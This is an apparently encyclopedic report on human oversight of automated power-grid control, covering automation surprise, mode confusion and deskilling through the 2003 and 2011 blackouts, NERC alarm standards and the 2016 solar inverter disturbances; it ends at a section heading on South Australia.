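# Human oversight of automated power-grid controllers: automation surprise, mode confusion and loss of operator skill

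## How people and automation share control of a power grid

An electric power grid connects power plants to the homes, factories and offices that use their electricity. People in control rooms run it day and night, sharing the work with several layers of automatic equipment. They oversee this equipment by watching it, judging whether it is doing the right thing and taking over when it is not. Three problems recur in this oversight: automation behaves in ways its supervisors did not expect, supervisors mistake which setting a controller is in, and people lose the ability to do the controller's job by hand. All three are older than modern artificial intelligence, but they matter again because engineers now want to bring machine learning into the control room, first to advise people and perhaps later to act on its own.

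The word "operator" has two meanings in this field. A grid operator is the company or public body that runs a network. A control-room operator is the person on shift who monitors that network and gives or carries out instructions.

### What has to stay in balance

The current in an alternating-current grid cycles back and forth at a frequency shared by everyone on the network, 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe. Grids store little electricity, so power plants have to match what customers use almost instantly. When they produce too little, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls; when they produce too much, it rises. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the US federal energy regulator, explains that large deviations can damage turbine blades, and that at very low frequencies automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest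 of the system, which is called load shedding.

Voltage is a more local matter. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work for the customer. If an area has too little reactive power, its voltage sags and, in the worst case, collapses; if it has too much, its voltage can rise until current arcs across the insulation. Lightly loaded lines feed reactive power into the network and heavily loaded lines absorb it, so low demand can be as difficult to manage as high demand.

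Grid operators must also manage the load on individual lines. Electricity divides among all the available paths in a network, and operators cannot direct it with a valve as they could water. Current heats a line, and every line has a thermal limit. If a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the others, which may overload and disconnect in turn, so a local fault can grow into a cascade of failures. Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid always be able to lose its most important single line or generator without pushing anything else past its limits. According to FERC, control-room operators generally have no more than 30 minutes after such a loss to return the system to a state in which it could survive the next one.

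### Who acts, and how fast

Much of this happens too quickly for people. The layers of control differ mainly in their speed.

| Time scale | What or who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection: relays and circuit breakers | A relay detects a fault and a breaker disconnects the line or machine |
| Seconds | Plant controllers | Each plant adjusts its own output to the frequency or voltage it measures |
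| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control | A central computer adjusts many plants to restore frequency and planned exchanges with neighbours |
| Minutes to hours | Control-room operators | People switch lines and voltage equipment, change plant output or, as a last resort, disconnect customers |

Relays respond to faults on power lines automatically, and the control-room operator learns of it afterwards. When lightning strikes a line, for example, a relay that continuously measures current and voltage detects the fault and trips a circuit breaker. Many faults clear by themselves, so the relay often reconnects the line after a preset delay. If the fault is still there, the relay disconnects the line again and leaves it disconnected. Backup relays wait a little longer and act if the first relay fails, but they disconnect a larger part of the network.

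When a large generator fails, the slower layers of control respond too. In FERC's example, the sudden loss of a plant in Kentucky makes the frequency dip from Miami to Toronto. The momentum of all the other spinning machines slows the fall. Governors, devices that control the force driving each turbine, begin to raise output within a fraction of a second. Automatic generation control then adjusts the plants in one area from a central location to bring the frequency back to its target. After that, human operators rebuild the reserve used up in the event and check that the grid again meets the N-1 rule.

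Accounts differ on how much this leaves for people to do. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), from a US government laboratory, reports that there is little automation and that people perform most control actions, often by telephone with field crews and other control rooms. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022), several of whose authors work for French and Dutch grid operators, describes decades of steady automation. Control-room operators used to forecast demand, dispatch power plants and reconnect lines by hand. Software or automatic equipment now does much of that, and automatic voltage control is spreading. Planned switching, outage studies and emergency response are still manual in most control rooms.

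The two accounts are compatible because the commands that leave a control room still come mostly from people, even though people no longer do many of the tasks they once did. The loss of those tasks matters more for loss of skill. Marot and colleagues expect that people will manage almost nothing in real time except faults that automatic reclosing cannot clear. Such work would be rare, much like dispatching plants by hand after automatic generation control has failed.

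### One overload, from the meter to a person's decision

Anderson and colleagues work through an example on a synthetic network. Three lines run between Seattle and Renton. One is out of service, but nothing is overloaded yet because the other two each carry about 70 per cent of their thermal limit.

Instruments in substations measure currents and voltages and record whether each breaker is open or closed. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects these readings and carries commands back to the equipment. Even a small or mid-sized grid operator receives thousands of measurements every few seconds, and some are wrong or missing.

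The state estimator reconciles conflicting measurements. It is part of the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that handles alarms, network calculations and generation control. It calculates the voltages across the whole network that best fit all the measurements, giving less weight to less precise meters. If the meters at a substation show 500 megawatts flowing in and 460 flowing out, at least one must be wrong, because power cannot build up there. Readings from nearby substations help identify which. Control-room operators do a rough version of this check by eye.

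Contingency analysis uses the estimated state to predict what would happen if a line were lost. The program removes one line from its model, calculates how the power would redistribute itself, then puts the line back and removes another. A run for an area as large as the western North American grid may cover more than 9,000 such cases. US standards require an assessment at least every 30 minutes. Most grid operators run one every five minutes, which leaves time to fix a failed calculation. In the example, the program finds that losing one of the two Seattle–Renton lines would load the other to 34.8 per cent above its limit, and it classes the case as harmful.

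The warning appears on a display. An experienced control-room operator may have already predicted the overload by simple addition, because if one line fails, the other has to carry 70 plus 70, or 140 per cent. The program's figure is a little lower, presumably because some of the power would flow along other routes.

A human operator now has to choose a remedy. The operator looks for the cause, drafts a set of actions, tests them against the present state of the grid and other possible failures, and submits them to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the whole region. Measures that cost nothing, such as switching a line, come first. Changes to the output of power plants come next, and these cost money because they replace cheap generation with more expensive generation. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. If the flows scale in proportion, the operator in this example needs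 to reduce the flow on each line from 70 to about 52 per cent of its limit.

The operator in this example responds to a predicted overload that never happens. The prediction concerns an equipment loss that may not occur, and it is only as good as the steps before it. If the EMS shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the program analyses the wrong network. Contingency analysis also has limitations that Anderson and colleagues think users often overlook. It assumes that the grid settles down after the loss, checks only against limits set in advance, and generally does not follow the further equipment that would trip as a result. An empty list of violations is therefore reassuring, but it does not prove that the grid would withstand the losses analysed.

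### Losing track of the automation

The control-room operator in this chain needs, and can lose, what psychologists call situation awareness. A widely used account by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the state of a system, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In the example, the operator perceives that the third line is out, understands that the other two are carrying its share, and anticipates that losing one would overload the other.

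In *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) found that account too narrow because it places awareness in one person's head. They studied telephone transcripts from the 2003 North American blackout and interviews with experts, and saw control-room operators calling their neighbours for information that their own displays could have given them. Some calls were to confirm a reading. Others concerned things no meter measures, such as what the neighbour had decided and was about to do. On this view, if a controller acts without announcing its plans, better measurements cannot give operators the information they are missing.

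A person supervising automation is out of the loop when they have lost track of the process it controls. For example, a control-room operator might take over from failed voltage software without knowing that it has already switched in every available capacitor. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something the people responsible did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. For example, a crew could take a line out for maintenance, and an automatic scheme could treat the open line as a fault and shut down a hydroelectric plant.

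Many surprises involve modes, the settings that determine how a controller responds to a given input. For example, a transformer with an automatic tap changer corrects a low voltage in automatic mode but not in manual mode. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode a controller is in, or about what that mode does. It can occur when a crew has left a tap changer in manual mode and a control-room operator waits for it to correct the voltage.

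The remaining two terms concern habits that build up over time. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task by hand because automation does it, as when staff who used to write their own switching sequences can no longer write one without the software. Automation bias is accepting an automated output, or the absence of one, without adequate checking. For example, a control-room operator might schedule plants from a demand forecast that is plainly inconsistent with the weather outside.

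### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why these problems arise together. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, but noted at the start that even highly automated systems "such as electric power networks" need people.

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards people as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which amount to monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

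The skill needed to take over from automation fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to understand what the plant is currently doing, which takes time. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Takeovers also happen when something is wrong, so they demand more skill than usual from operators who are out of practice.

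Monitoring is also unreliable, according to this argument. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarm system fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and with more variables, the person cannot check them in real time and can judge only whether the outcome seems acceptable. Good automatic control may even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

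Bainbridge based her recommendations on how quickly a failure develops, and did not conclude that people should automate less. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, she recommended that operators practice regularly, either on the real plant for a short period in each shift or on a simulator, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has imagined. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training because it needs human intervention least often.

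Bainbridge's reasoning is strong, but it is supported by experiments from other settings and includes no measurements from a grid control room. It also fits some grid tasks better than others. Bainbridge allows that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, and control-room operators who plan outages and switch lines every week do more than monitor. The argument applies most strongly where automation has done a whole task for years, as with the dispatch of power plants. It would apply even more strongly if new software took over switching. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by staff at the French grid operator RTE, describes today's operators as having a deep knowledge of their part of the grid. It lists over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging side effects an assistant could have in a control room. This is an informed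 forecast, but the paper offers no data for it.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

The word "automated" is too coarse to describe how people and machines share control of a grid. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A machine can take over each stage to a greater or lesser degree.

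Grid control can be divided into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do and acting. Automation covers more of these stages for some tasks than for others. Automatic generation control handles all four for frequency. It measures the deviation, calculates the correction, selects the plants and sends them instructions. For an overloaded line, only the first two stages are automated. SCADA gathers the data, the state estimator and contingency analysis interpret it, and a person decides what to do and acts. The degree of automation can also vary within a stage. Decision software, for example, may list several options, recommend one, or select one and proceed unless somebody objects.

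Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effect on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Their model is a framework for asking these questions and cannot by itself predict how a given tool will affect a given control room, but it does clarify the difference between an AI assistant and an AI controller. An AI assistant, meaning a machine-learning system that recommends actions for a person to carry out or approve, extends automation into the third stage. An AI controller carries out actions itself, which extends automation to the fourth stage as well and removes the last point at which a person would have to think before an action is taken.

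### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what the public knows about automation trouble on grids comes from incident reports. These give detailed accounts of real control rooms under pressure and can prove that a given kind of failure happens, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces the continent's reliability standards, has published an analysis of lost energy management system (EMS) functions. It counted 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month, all reported voluntarily by grid operators. Nobody files a report when the software works, or when someone spots a bad reading and corrects it, so incident reports can't show whether automation prevents more trouble than it causes. Bainbridge noted a related bias in 1983. People report some types of error more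 readily than others, and those with figures on designers' mistakes are reluctant to publish them.

Incident reports also suffer from hindsight. Because their writers know the outcome, they can pick out the one alarm that mattered from hundreds that did not, and a decision that was sensible at the time looks careless later. Guttromson and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking why the operators' view of events had made sense to them at the time. Interviews and recorded calls are well suited to that question because they reveal beliefs and doubts that event logs do not contain. But memories change after a well-publicised failure, and recordings capture only what people said aloud.

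Unlike either of these, simulator experiments let researchers put similar people in the same situation, vary the automation and compare the results. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*, for instance, used an air-traffic simulator with two settings. In the highly automated setting, the system resolved short-term conflicts between aircraft by itself. In the other, it highlighted the aircraft up to 60 seconds ahead and left the controller to act. Such comparisons can isolate the effect of automation on attention. They are much less informative about deskilling, because it takes years and a session lasts only hours. Another limitation is that participants usually suspect that something is about to go wrong.

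That study comes from aviation, as does much of the research on these questions. Much of the rest comes from nuclear plants and medicine. General findings about attention and memory probably carry over to grids, because the people are much the same. Error rates and reaction times are less likely to. A crew can often shut down a chemical plant when in doubt, but grid operators have to keep the grid running while they look for the fault. The flows on their lines also change when operators in other control rooms on the same grid act.

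## The 2003 North American blackout: failed alarms and a disabled state estimator

On 14 August 2003 several power lines in northern Ohio touched trees and disconnected. About an hour after the first of FirstEnergy's main lines failed, a blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario, an area home to about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) draws on recorded telephone calls, computer logs and interviews, so readers can compare what the network was doing with what people in the control rooms thought it was doing.

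FirstEnergy was the grid operator for the area around Cleveland and Akron, where the blackout began. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring network. MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest, oversaw FirstEnergy, and PJM, another reliability coordinator, oversaw AEP. FirstEnergy's main lines ran at 345 kilovolts (kV), and its weaker secondary network ran at 138 kV.

### What the network did and what people believed

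| Time | On the network | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15–13:07 | A line in MISO's region is out of service | MISO's state estimator still has the line in service and gives a bad result. An analyst corrects this but leaves the automatic runs switched off |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generating unit near Cleveland, shuts down | FirstEnergy asks other plants for voltage support and considers the day fairly normal |
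| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio hits a tree and disconnects | MISO's model still has it in service |
| 14:14 | Voltages are already sagging | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP sees this and telephones. FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and fails at 44 per cent of its rated load | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO knows |
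| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and fails at 88 per cent | MISO sees an overload and calls at 15:36. FirstEnergy's operators suspect a problem on another network |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good, at 93 per cent of its emergency rating | A minute later a FirstEnergy operator reports that the computers are not updating |
| About 15:45 | The 138 kV lines are overloading and failing | FirstEnergy's shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
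| 16:06 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins | Nobody has disconnected any customers to relieve the lines |

The investigators modelled the grid as it stood just before 15:05 and found that it could still survive the loss of any single line or plant. It lost that ability when the Harding–Chamberlin line failed. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore it, but the next line failed after 27 minutes.

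An engineer whom the US Department of Energy sent to FirstEnergy the week after the blackout recalled in a lecture at Texas A&M (2025) that hardly anyone had thought the system was close to catastrophe. NERC's assessment for that summer had not listed Ohio as an area of particular concern. The control-room operators had no particular reason to be suspicious when alarms stopped appearing on their screens.

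### How the alarms stopped

An alarm processor compares incoming data with a set of limits and expected states. If a breaker opens or a voltage falls too low, it sounds a tone and adds a line to a list. The Task Force adopted FirstEnergy's analysis that the program stalled while handling one alarm shortly after 14:14. It never finished that alarm, and new data piled up until the program's memory buffers overflowed. The EMS had no function to alert operators when the alarm processor failed.

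Most of the EMS kept working. It still received measurements from the substations, let operators open and close breakers from their desks, and sent correct data to MISO and AEP. Anyone at FirstEnergy who opened the right display could have seen which lines were out of service. But an EMS has many displays, and operators rely on alarms to know which one to open. If they had known the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays one by one, though slowly and with some difficulty.

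The operators did not know that the alarm processor had stopped, because an empty alarm list looks the same when the grid is healthy. An empty list usually does mean a healthy grid, and the operators trusted it. This was a form of automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in laboratories.

When the server hosting FirstEnergy's alarm program failed at 14:41, the system moved all the server's programs to a standby computer, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The standby failed 13 minutes later. A standby computer protects against hardware failure, but much less against a software fault that moves with the program.

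With both servers down, some displays took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Automatic generation control also stopped, but this apparently had no effect on the blackout. Several pen recorders in the control room drew flat lines because their pens stayed at the last valid reading. Investigators found no sign that an operator noticed or reported this, although two people mentioned "flatlining" on a recorded line at 15:01.

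The failures triggered automatic warnings, but these went to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had solved the problem. The alarm program had started but still produced no alarms. The staff had not told the control room about the failure, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in again. They first learned that the alarms had failed at 15:42, from an operator. The staff and operators considered restarting the whole EMS, but the operators did not want to lose the functions that still worked while the grid was in trouble. A full restart early the next morning fixed the fault.

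Some of FirstEnergy's staff had seen alarms fail before. One told investigators that the failure was not unusual and had not surprised him. One control-room operator's log mentions the loss of alarms in an entry at 14:14, but nobody established whether he wrote it then or added it later. If he wrote it then, he knew about the loss for almost an hour and a half, and investigators found no indication that he told anyone.

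### Why the operators discounted the telephone calls

AEP called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask about the brief loss of the Star–South Canton line. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. Twenty minutes later they discussed the call and were uneasy at having no indication of the event, but they did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that a relay at its end of the line had confirmed the loss. The FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and therefore saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its relay data as a "fluke".

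After 15:35 the operators received many calls in quick succession. A power plant reported voltage spikes. FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania asked whether something had happened near Lake Erie. The Perry nuclear plant called three times, the last time to warn that it might soon disconnect. By then the operators accepted that something was wrong, but one of them thought it must be "somebody else's problem". That was a reasonable guess given an empty alarm list, because a disturbance on a neighbouring network can also make local voltages fluctuate.

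At 15:45 a call from a tree-trimming crew made the confusion worse. The crew reported seeing a line strike a tree but named the wrong line. The operator checked that line, found power flowing on it and had no reason to look at the line that had actually failed.

In each of these exchanges, the operators checked sound information from outside against a display that had stopped working. More calls would not necessarily have helped, because someone first had to doubt the display. That would have been easier if the clues had reached the same person, but the operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the others, and each operator kept a separate handwritten log. FirstEnergy also had no set routine for briefing the next shift, and the control room had no wall map of the network to show which lines were out.

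### The forgotten setting at MISO

MISO should have been able to catch what FirstEnergy missed. It normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and used the result for contingency analysis. At 12:15 the estimator produced a result that did not fit the measurements. An analyst found that the model still showed a line as in service when it was out, because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for that line's status. To work on the problem, he turned off the estimator's automatic trigger. By 13:07 he had good results from both the estimator and the contingency analysis. Believing that everything was back to normal, he went to lunch without turning the trigger back on.

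This is a case of mode confusion because the analyst believed the estimator was running automatically, when it would run only if somebody started it. The last result was correct when he left, so the screen may have looked normal. Showing the result's age would have been more useful at that point than showing its quality.

Somebody noticed the setting and corrected it at about 14:40, 25 minutes before FirstEnergy lost its first main line, so retellings of the blackout can make too much of this slip. MISO lacked a working estimator during the critical hour because of a second missing link, this time for the Stuart–Atlanta line. That line belonged to a network under PJM's supervision, and its loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, but it meant that the measured flows no longer matched the model. At 15:09 an engineer told a MISO operator that this line seemed to be the cause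 of the problem, and the operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. They called PJM at about 15:30 to check. Contingency analysis finally worked at 15:41.

The forgotten trigger setting still seems to have done harm by delaying the discovery of a different fault. With the trigger on, the estimator would probably have failed within minutes of 14:02, and the search for the cause could have begun then. That search took about an hour, so it might have ended at about the time Harding–Chamberlin failed, when a working contingency analysis would have been most valuable. Nobody can know, however, whether an earlier search would have gone the same way.

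The Task Force is not quite consistent about what MISO could see. It treats contingency analysis as out of service for most of the afternoon, but also records that the program listed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's network. MISO regarded both its state estimator and its contingency analysis as unfinished at the time, so a list of several hundred violations was not much of a warning.

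### How each failure concealed the other

FirstEnergy was supposed to tell MISO, its coordinator, when it lost an important line, and MISO was supposed to tell FirstEnergy when it saw a danger. FirstEnergy could not report the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line because it did not know that the line had failed. MISO received the raw breaker signals, but its software did not use them to identify failed lines, so its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They discovered the failure that evening in a log.

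Another MISO program monitored groups of important lines. It also modeled Harding–Chamberlin as in service, so it predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper were lost. When MISO called FirstEnergy at 15:36 to discuss the possible loss of Hanna–Juniper, the line had already been out for four minutes, but neither party knew this at the start of the call.

AEP and PJM had a better view, but AEP's contingency analysis covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the overload on Star–South Canton. Once AEP saw the overload, it asked PJM to cut 350 megawatts of power trades to relieve the line. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 megawatts, and the line failed while people were discussing why this one was so large. The investigators later calculated that the cut would have done little anyway, since most of the power on the line was going to customers in the area.

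FirstEnergy also had its own contingency analysis. It had caused trouble in automatic operation since 1995, so staff ran it by hand when they had doubts about the grid. Investigators concluded that the model was probably running that afternoon and that nobody consulted it. The alarm program had stopped and MISO's estimator had the wrong setting, but this tool may have been available to staff who saw no reason to use it.

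### The load shedding that could have stopped it

By mid-afternoon, disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron was the only measure likely to work. The Task Force estimated that disconnecting 500 megawatts of demand just before the Star–South Canton line failed at 15:41 would have lowered its load from 91 to 87 per cent of its emergency rating. Disconnecting another 500 would have lowered it to 81 per cent. That might not have saved the line, because the tree was still there, but judging by the model, it would have saved Sammis–Star later on.

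After 15:41, FirstEnergy would have had to disconnect more load. To bring the Sammis–Star line down from 120 to 101 per cent of its rating, it would have needed to disconnect 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of what its customers were using at 15:00. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts. The investigators are less sure how late FirstEnergy could have acted. They conclude in one place that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts at any time before 16:06 could have averted the blackout, and in another that it may have been too late even by 15:46.

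These figures come from a model and show what would have been enough electrically, not whether FirstEnergy could have shed the load in time. It had few breakers that could disconnect customers by remote control. Its emergency plan dealt mainly with energy shortages and depended on sending people out to switch districts off in rotation. It had no automatic scheme for shedding load when voltage fell.

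### Trees, training and procedures

There is a good case that the software was secondary. All three main lines failed while loaded within their ratings because trees had grown too close, and no alarm system could have prevented that. Without the trees there would probably have been no blackout that day. There is also a strong case that training was important. FirstEnergy's operators had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator practice. When they realised at about 15:45 that they were losing the system, they neither declared an emergency nor disconnected any customers. Working alarms would have given them this knowledge forty minutes earlier, but they might not have used it.

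The official findings also lean away from blaming a single faulty program. The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network, its inadequate awareness of what was happening, its failure to control tree growth, and weak support from the coordinators. Most of the items under awareness concern procedures. FirstEnergy had no procedure for keeping operators informed about the condition of their tools or for testing those tools properly after a repair, and its operators and computer staff communicated poorly. Trade journals drew similar conclusions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) gave the causes as operator error, line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, and its summary did not mention software. The last item is not quite right, since the investigators blamed the management of reactive power and said the shortage itself was not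 a cause. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) highlighted the finding that the causes were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages, which makes it harder to attribute the blackout to one program.

Tree contact caused the line failures but does not by itself explain the blackout, because trees hit lines every summer. FirstEnergy's five-year trimming cycle was ordinary for the industry, though the investigators thought the industry's ordinary practice was poor. The Stuart–Atlanta line also hit a tree that afternoon, and nobody lost power as a result. Grids usually survive such losses because people restore the N-1 margin before the next failure. At FirstEnergy, an hour passed without a response because the alarms had failed and nobody knew that the margin was gone. The evidence is thinnest on how training would have affected the operators' response,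 because they did not know they needed to respond.

The distinction between procedures and automation is also a little artificial. If a procedure had required the computer staff to ask the operators whether they were getting alarms after the restart at 15:08, the operators could have learned of the failure three minutes after the first main line was lost. This check would have taken little effort, but it is needed only where people depend on an alarm processor.

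### Eleven minutes in 2011

A much faster cascade than the 2003 one occurred on 8 September 2011, when an 11-minute disturbance left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico, according to FERC and NERC's *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). The whole San Diego area lost power. NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that sewage pumping stations lost power and beaches closed because of spills.

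The 2011 Pacific Southwest blackout started when one 500 kV line failed during maintenance work. Mirheydar (2012), in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, explains that the line's power moved onto the weaker networks beneath it, where voltages fell and equipment overloaded. Lines and generators then disconnected in turn. Automatic load shedding also operated, as did two automatic protection schemes, including "Safety Net", which separates parts of the grid from each other.

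Since the loss of a single line was enough to cause the 2011 blackout, the grid must have been outside the N-1 rule before anything failed. A useful warning would have had to come from contingency analysis or from studies made in advance. Once the line was gone, a control room that ran its analysis every five minutes would have had time for two runs. In 2003, better alarms could have given FirstEnergy's operators another hour. The operators in 2011 had much less time, and even working alarms would mostly have reported events that had already happened.

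### The alarm rule, and how far it reaches

In 2003 NERC's policies had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing critical control-room software, and NERC had no power to enforce the policies it did have. Under requirement R4 of its mandatory standard *TOP-010-1*, each body that operates a transmission network, or balances supply and demand in an area, must now have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control-room operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on reliability coordinators. In its petition for the standards, NERC listed the reports on the 2003 and 2011 blackouts among those it had considered in drafting them. The regulator issued its order on the standards in September 2016.

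The duty to notify the operators addresses a problem from 2003, when the automatic pages reached only the computer staff. But the rule does not require the monitor to be independent. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) allows it to be a separate system or an application inside the monitoring system, and gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. A heartbeat monitor checks for a regular signal from the alarm program and raises a warning when the signal stops.

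A simple alarm monitor might have missed FirstEnergy's failure. A monitor on the same two servers would have gone down with them at 14:54. One that checked only whether the alarm program was running could have missed the fault, as the computer staff did at 15:08. A stricter test would send an artificial alarm through the system every minute or so and check that it appeared on the operators' screens. The rule permits such a test but leaves the choice to the grid operator.

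The standards also cover the quality of network analysis, which was MISO's problem. Grid operators must have a procedure for showing this quality to control-room staff, and NERC suggests criteria such as whether the calculation reached a solution and how well it matches live data. MISO's result from 13:00 could have met both criteria and still been more than an hour out of date. Only the separate rule requiring a fresh assessment at least every 30 minutes protects against that.

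It is hard to tell from the published counts whether any of this has made control rooms safer. The voluntary reports that NERC analysed show that losses of EMS functions were still routine up to 2019. In slides on trends up to September 2021, NERC (2021) described losses of SCADA, and of state estimation and contingency analysis, as "stable". The alarm rule is meant to make failures known, not to prevent them, so these losses are not evidence against it. Judging the rule would require data on how long each failure lasted before an operator noticed. FirstEnergy's alarms failed shortly after 14:14, and the computer staff received the first clear report at 15:42. A count of events would record that as one loss, the same as a failure noticed within a minute.

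## Plant controllers that behaved in ways control rooms did not expect, 2016 to 2024

In 2003 the control room's own automation failed. In the incidents below, the control-room software mostly worked, and the surprises came from equipment that grid operators do not own: solar inverters, wind turbines, a steam turbine in Florida and the power supplies of data centres. Their automatic controls respond to voltage and frequency within a fraction of a second, using settings that an owner or manufacturer chose.

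Most of the surprises began with an ordinary short circuit on a line. A short circuit lowers the voltage over a wide area until breakers disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Grid operators expect power plants to stay connected and keep producing during the dip, which engineers call riding through the fault. A conventional generator does this largely because of its size and spinning mass. Solar plants and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics, so their response depends on software.

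### The Blue Cut Fire: a low frequency that never occurred

On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in the Cajon Pass in Southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 faults that day. Relays cleared all of them normally. At 11:45 a short circuit between two conductors of a 500 kV line lasted about 42 milliseconds, and solar output fell by 1,178 megawatts, although the fault had not cut off any solar plants. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces the loss to inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current.

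An inverter must stay in step with the grid, so a control called a phase-locked loop tracks the grid's voltage wave and calculates the frequency from it. The short circuit pulled the voltages on the two conductors towards each other, which suddenly shifted and distorted the wave. Over a few milliseconds, such a shift is hard to distinguish from a change in frequency. In one inverter model, the loop calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, although the real frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz. The settings required the inverter to disconnect within 10 milliseconds when the calculated frequency was that low. About 700 megawatts of generation disconnected this way and waited about five minutes before returning.

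Another 450 megawatts or so was lost because many inverters had a mode called momentary cessation, in which they stay connected but stop supplying current whenever the voltage leaves a band of 90 to 110 per cent of normal. They start again when the voltage recovers, but this time they took about two minutes to return to full output. Overcurrent protection disconnected about 100 megawatts more, and the manufacturers were still looking for the cause when NERC published its report.

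Nobody could have intervened within 10 milliseconds. Control-room operators could see afterwards that solar output had fallen, but their SCADA system took a reading only about every four seconds and did not show why output had dropped. A short interruption could fall between two readings, so NERC warned that the true losses may have been larger and that some events may have gone unrecorded. Once the local grid operators knew what to look for, they counted 11 such losses by May 2017, including four on the day of the fire.

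The settings came partly from a misreading of NERC's rules. Standard PRC-024-2 set a frequency range within which plants must not disconnect, and a table in it listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz. Manufacturers thought this meant plants must disconnect at that point, but the standard was meant to allow this if their equipment needed protection. They read the voltage rule too loosely. It prohibited tripping within a certain range, and manufacturers reasoned that an inverter that stops its current but stays connected has not tripped. Some called this riding through. A grid planner who heard that phrase and assumed that the plant would keep producing power misunderstood the mode, which is mode confusion even though nobody had touched a control.

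Electrical codes also required inverters to pass safety certification tests based on a standard for small generators on local networks, where engineers had long wanted generators to disconnect during disturbances. A solar developer could therefore install equipment that met one set of rules but conflicted with another.

The frequency problem was easy to fix. The manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, far longer than any distortion from a fault lasts. Momentary cessation was harder to remove. At least one manufacturer estimated that 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and the makers of some other inverters no longer existed. NERC therefore asked owners of such inverters to restore full output within five seconds where the equipment allowed it. Its simulations suggested that one fault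 could push the voltage at about 7,200 megawatts of solar plants below the 90 per cent threshold. If all these plants recovered quickly, the grid would withstand the fault. In one simulation in which they all disconnected, which NERC considered highly unlikely, frequency fell far enough to trigger automatic load shedding.

### South Australia: a limit on the number of voltage dips

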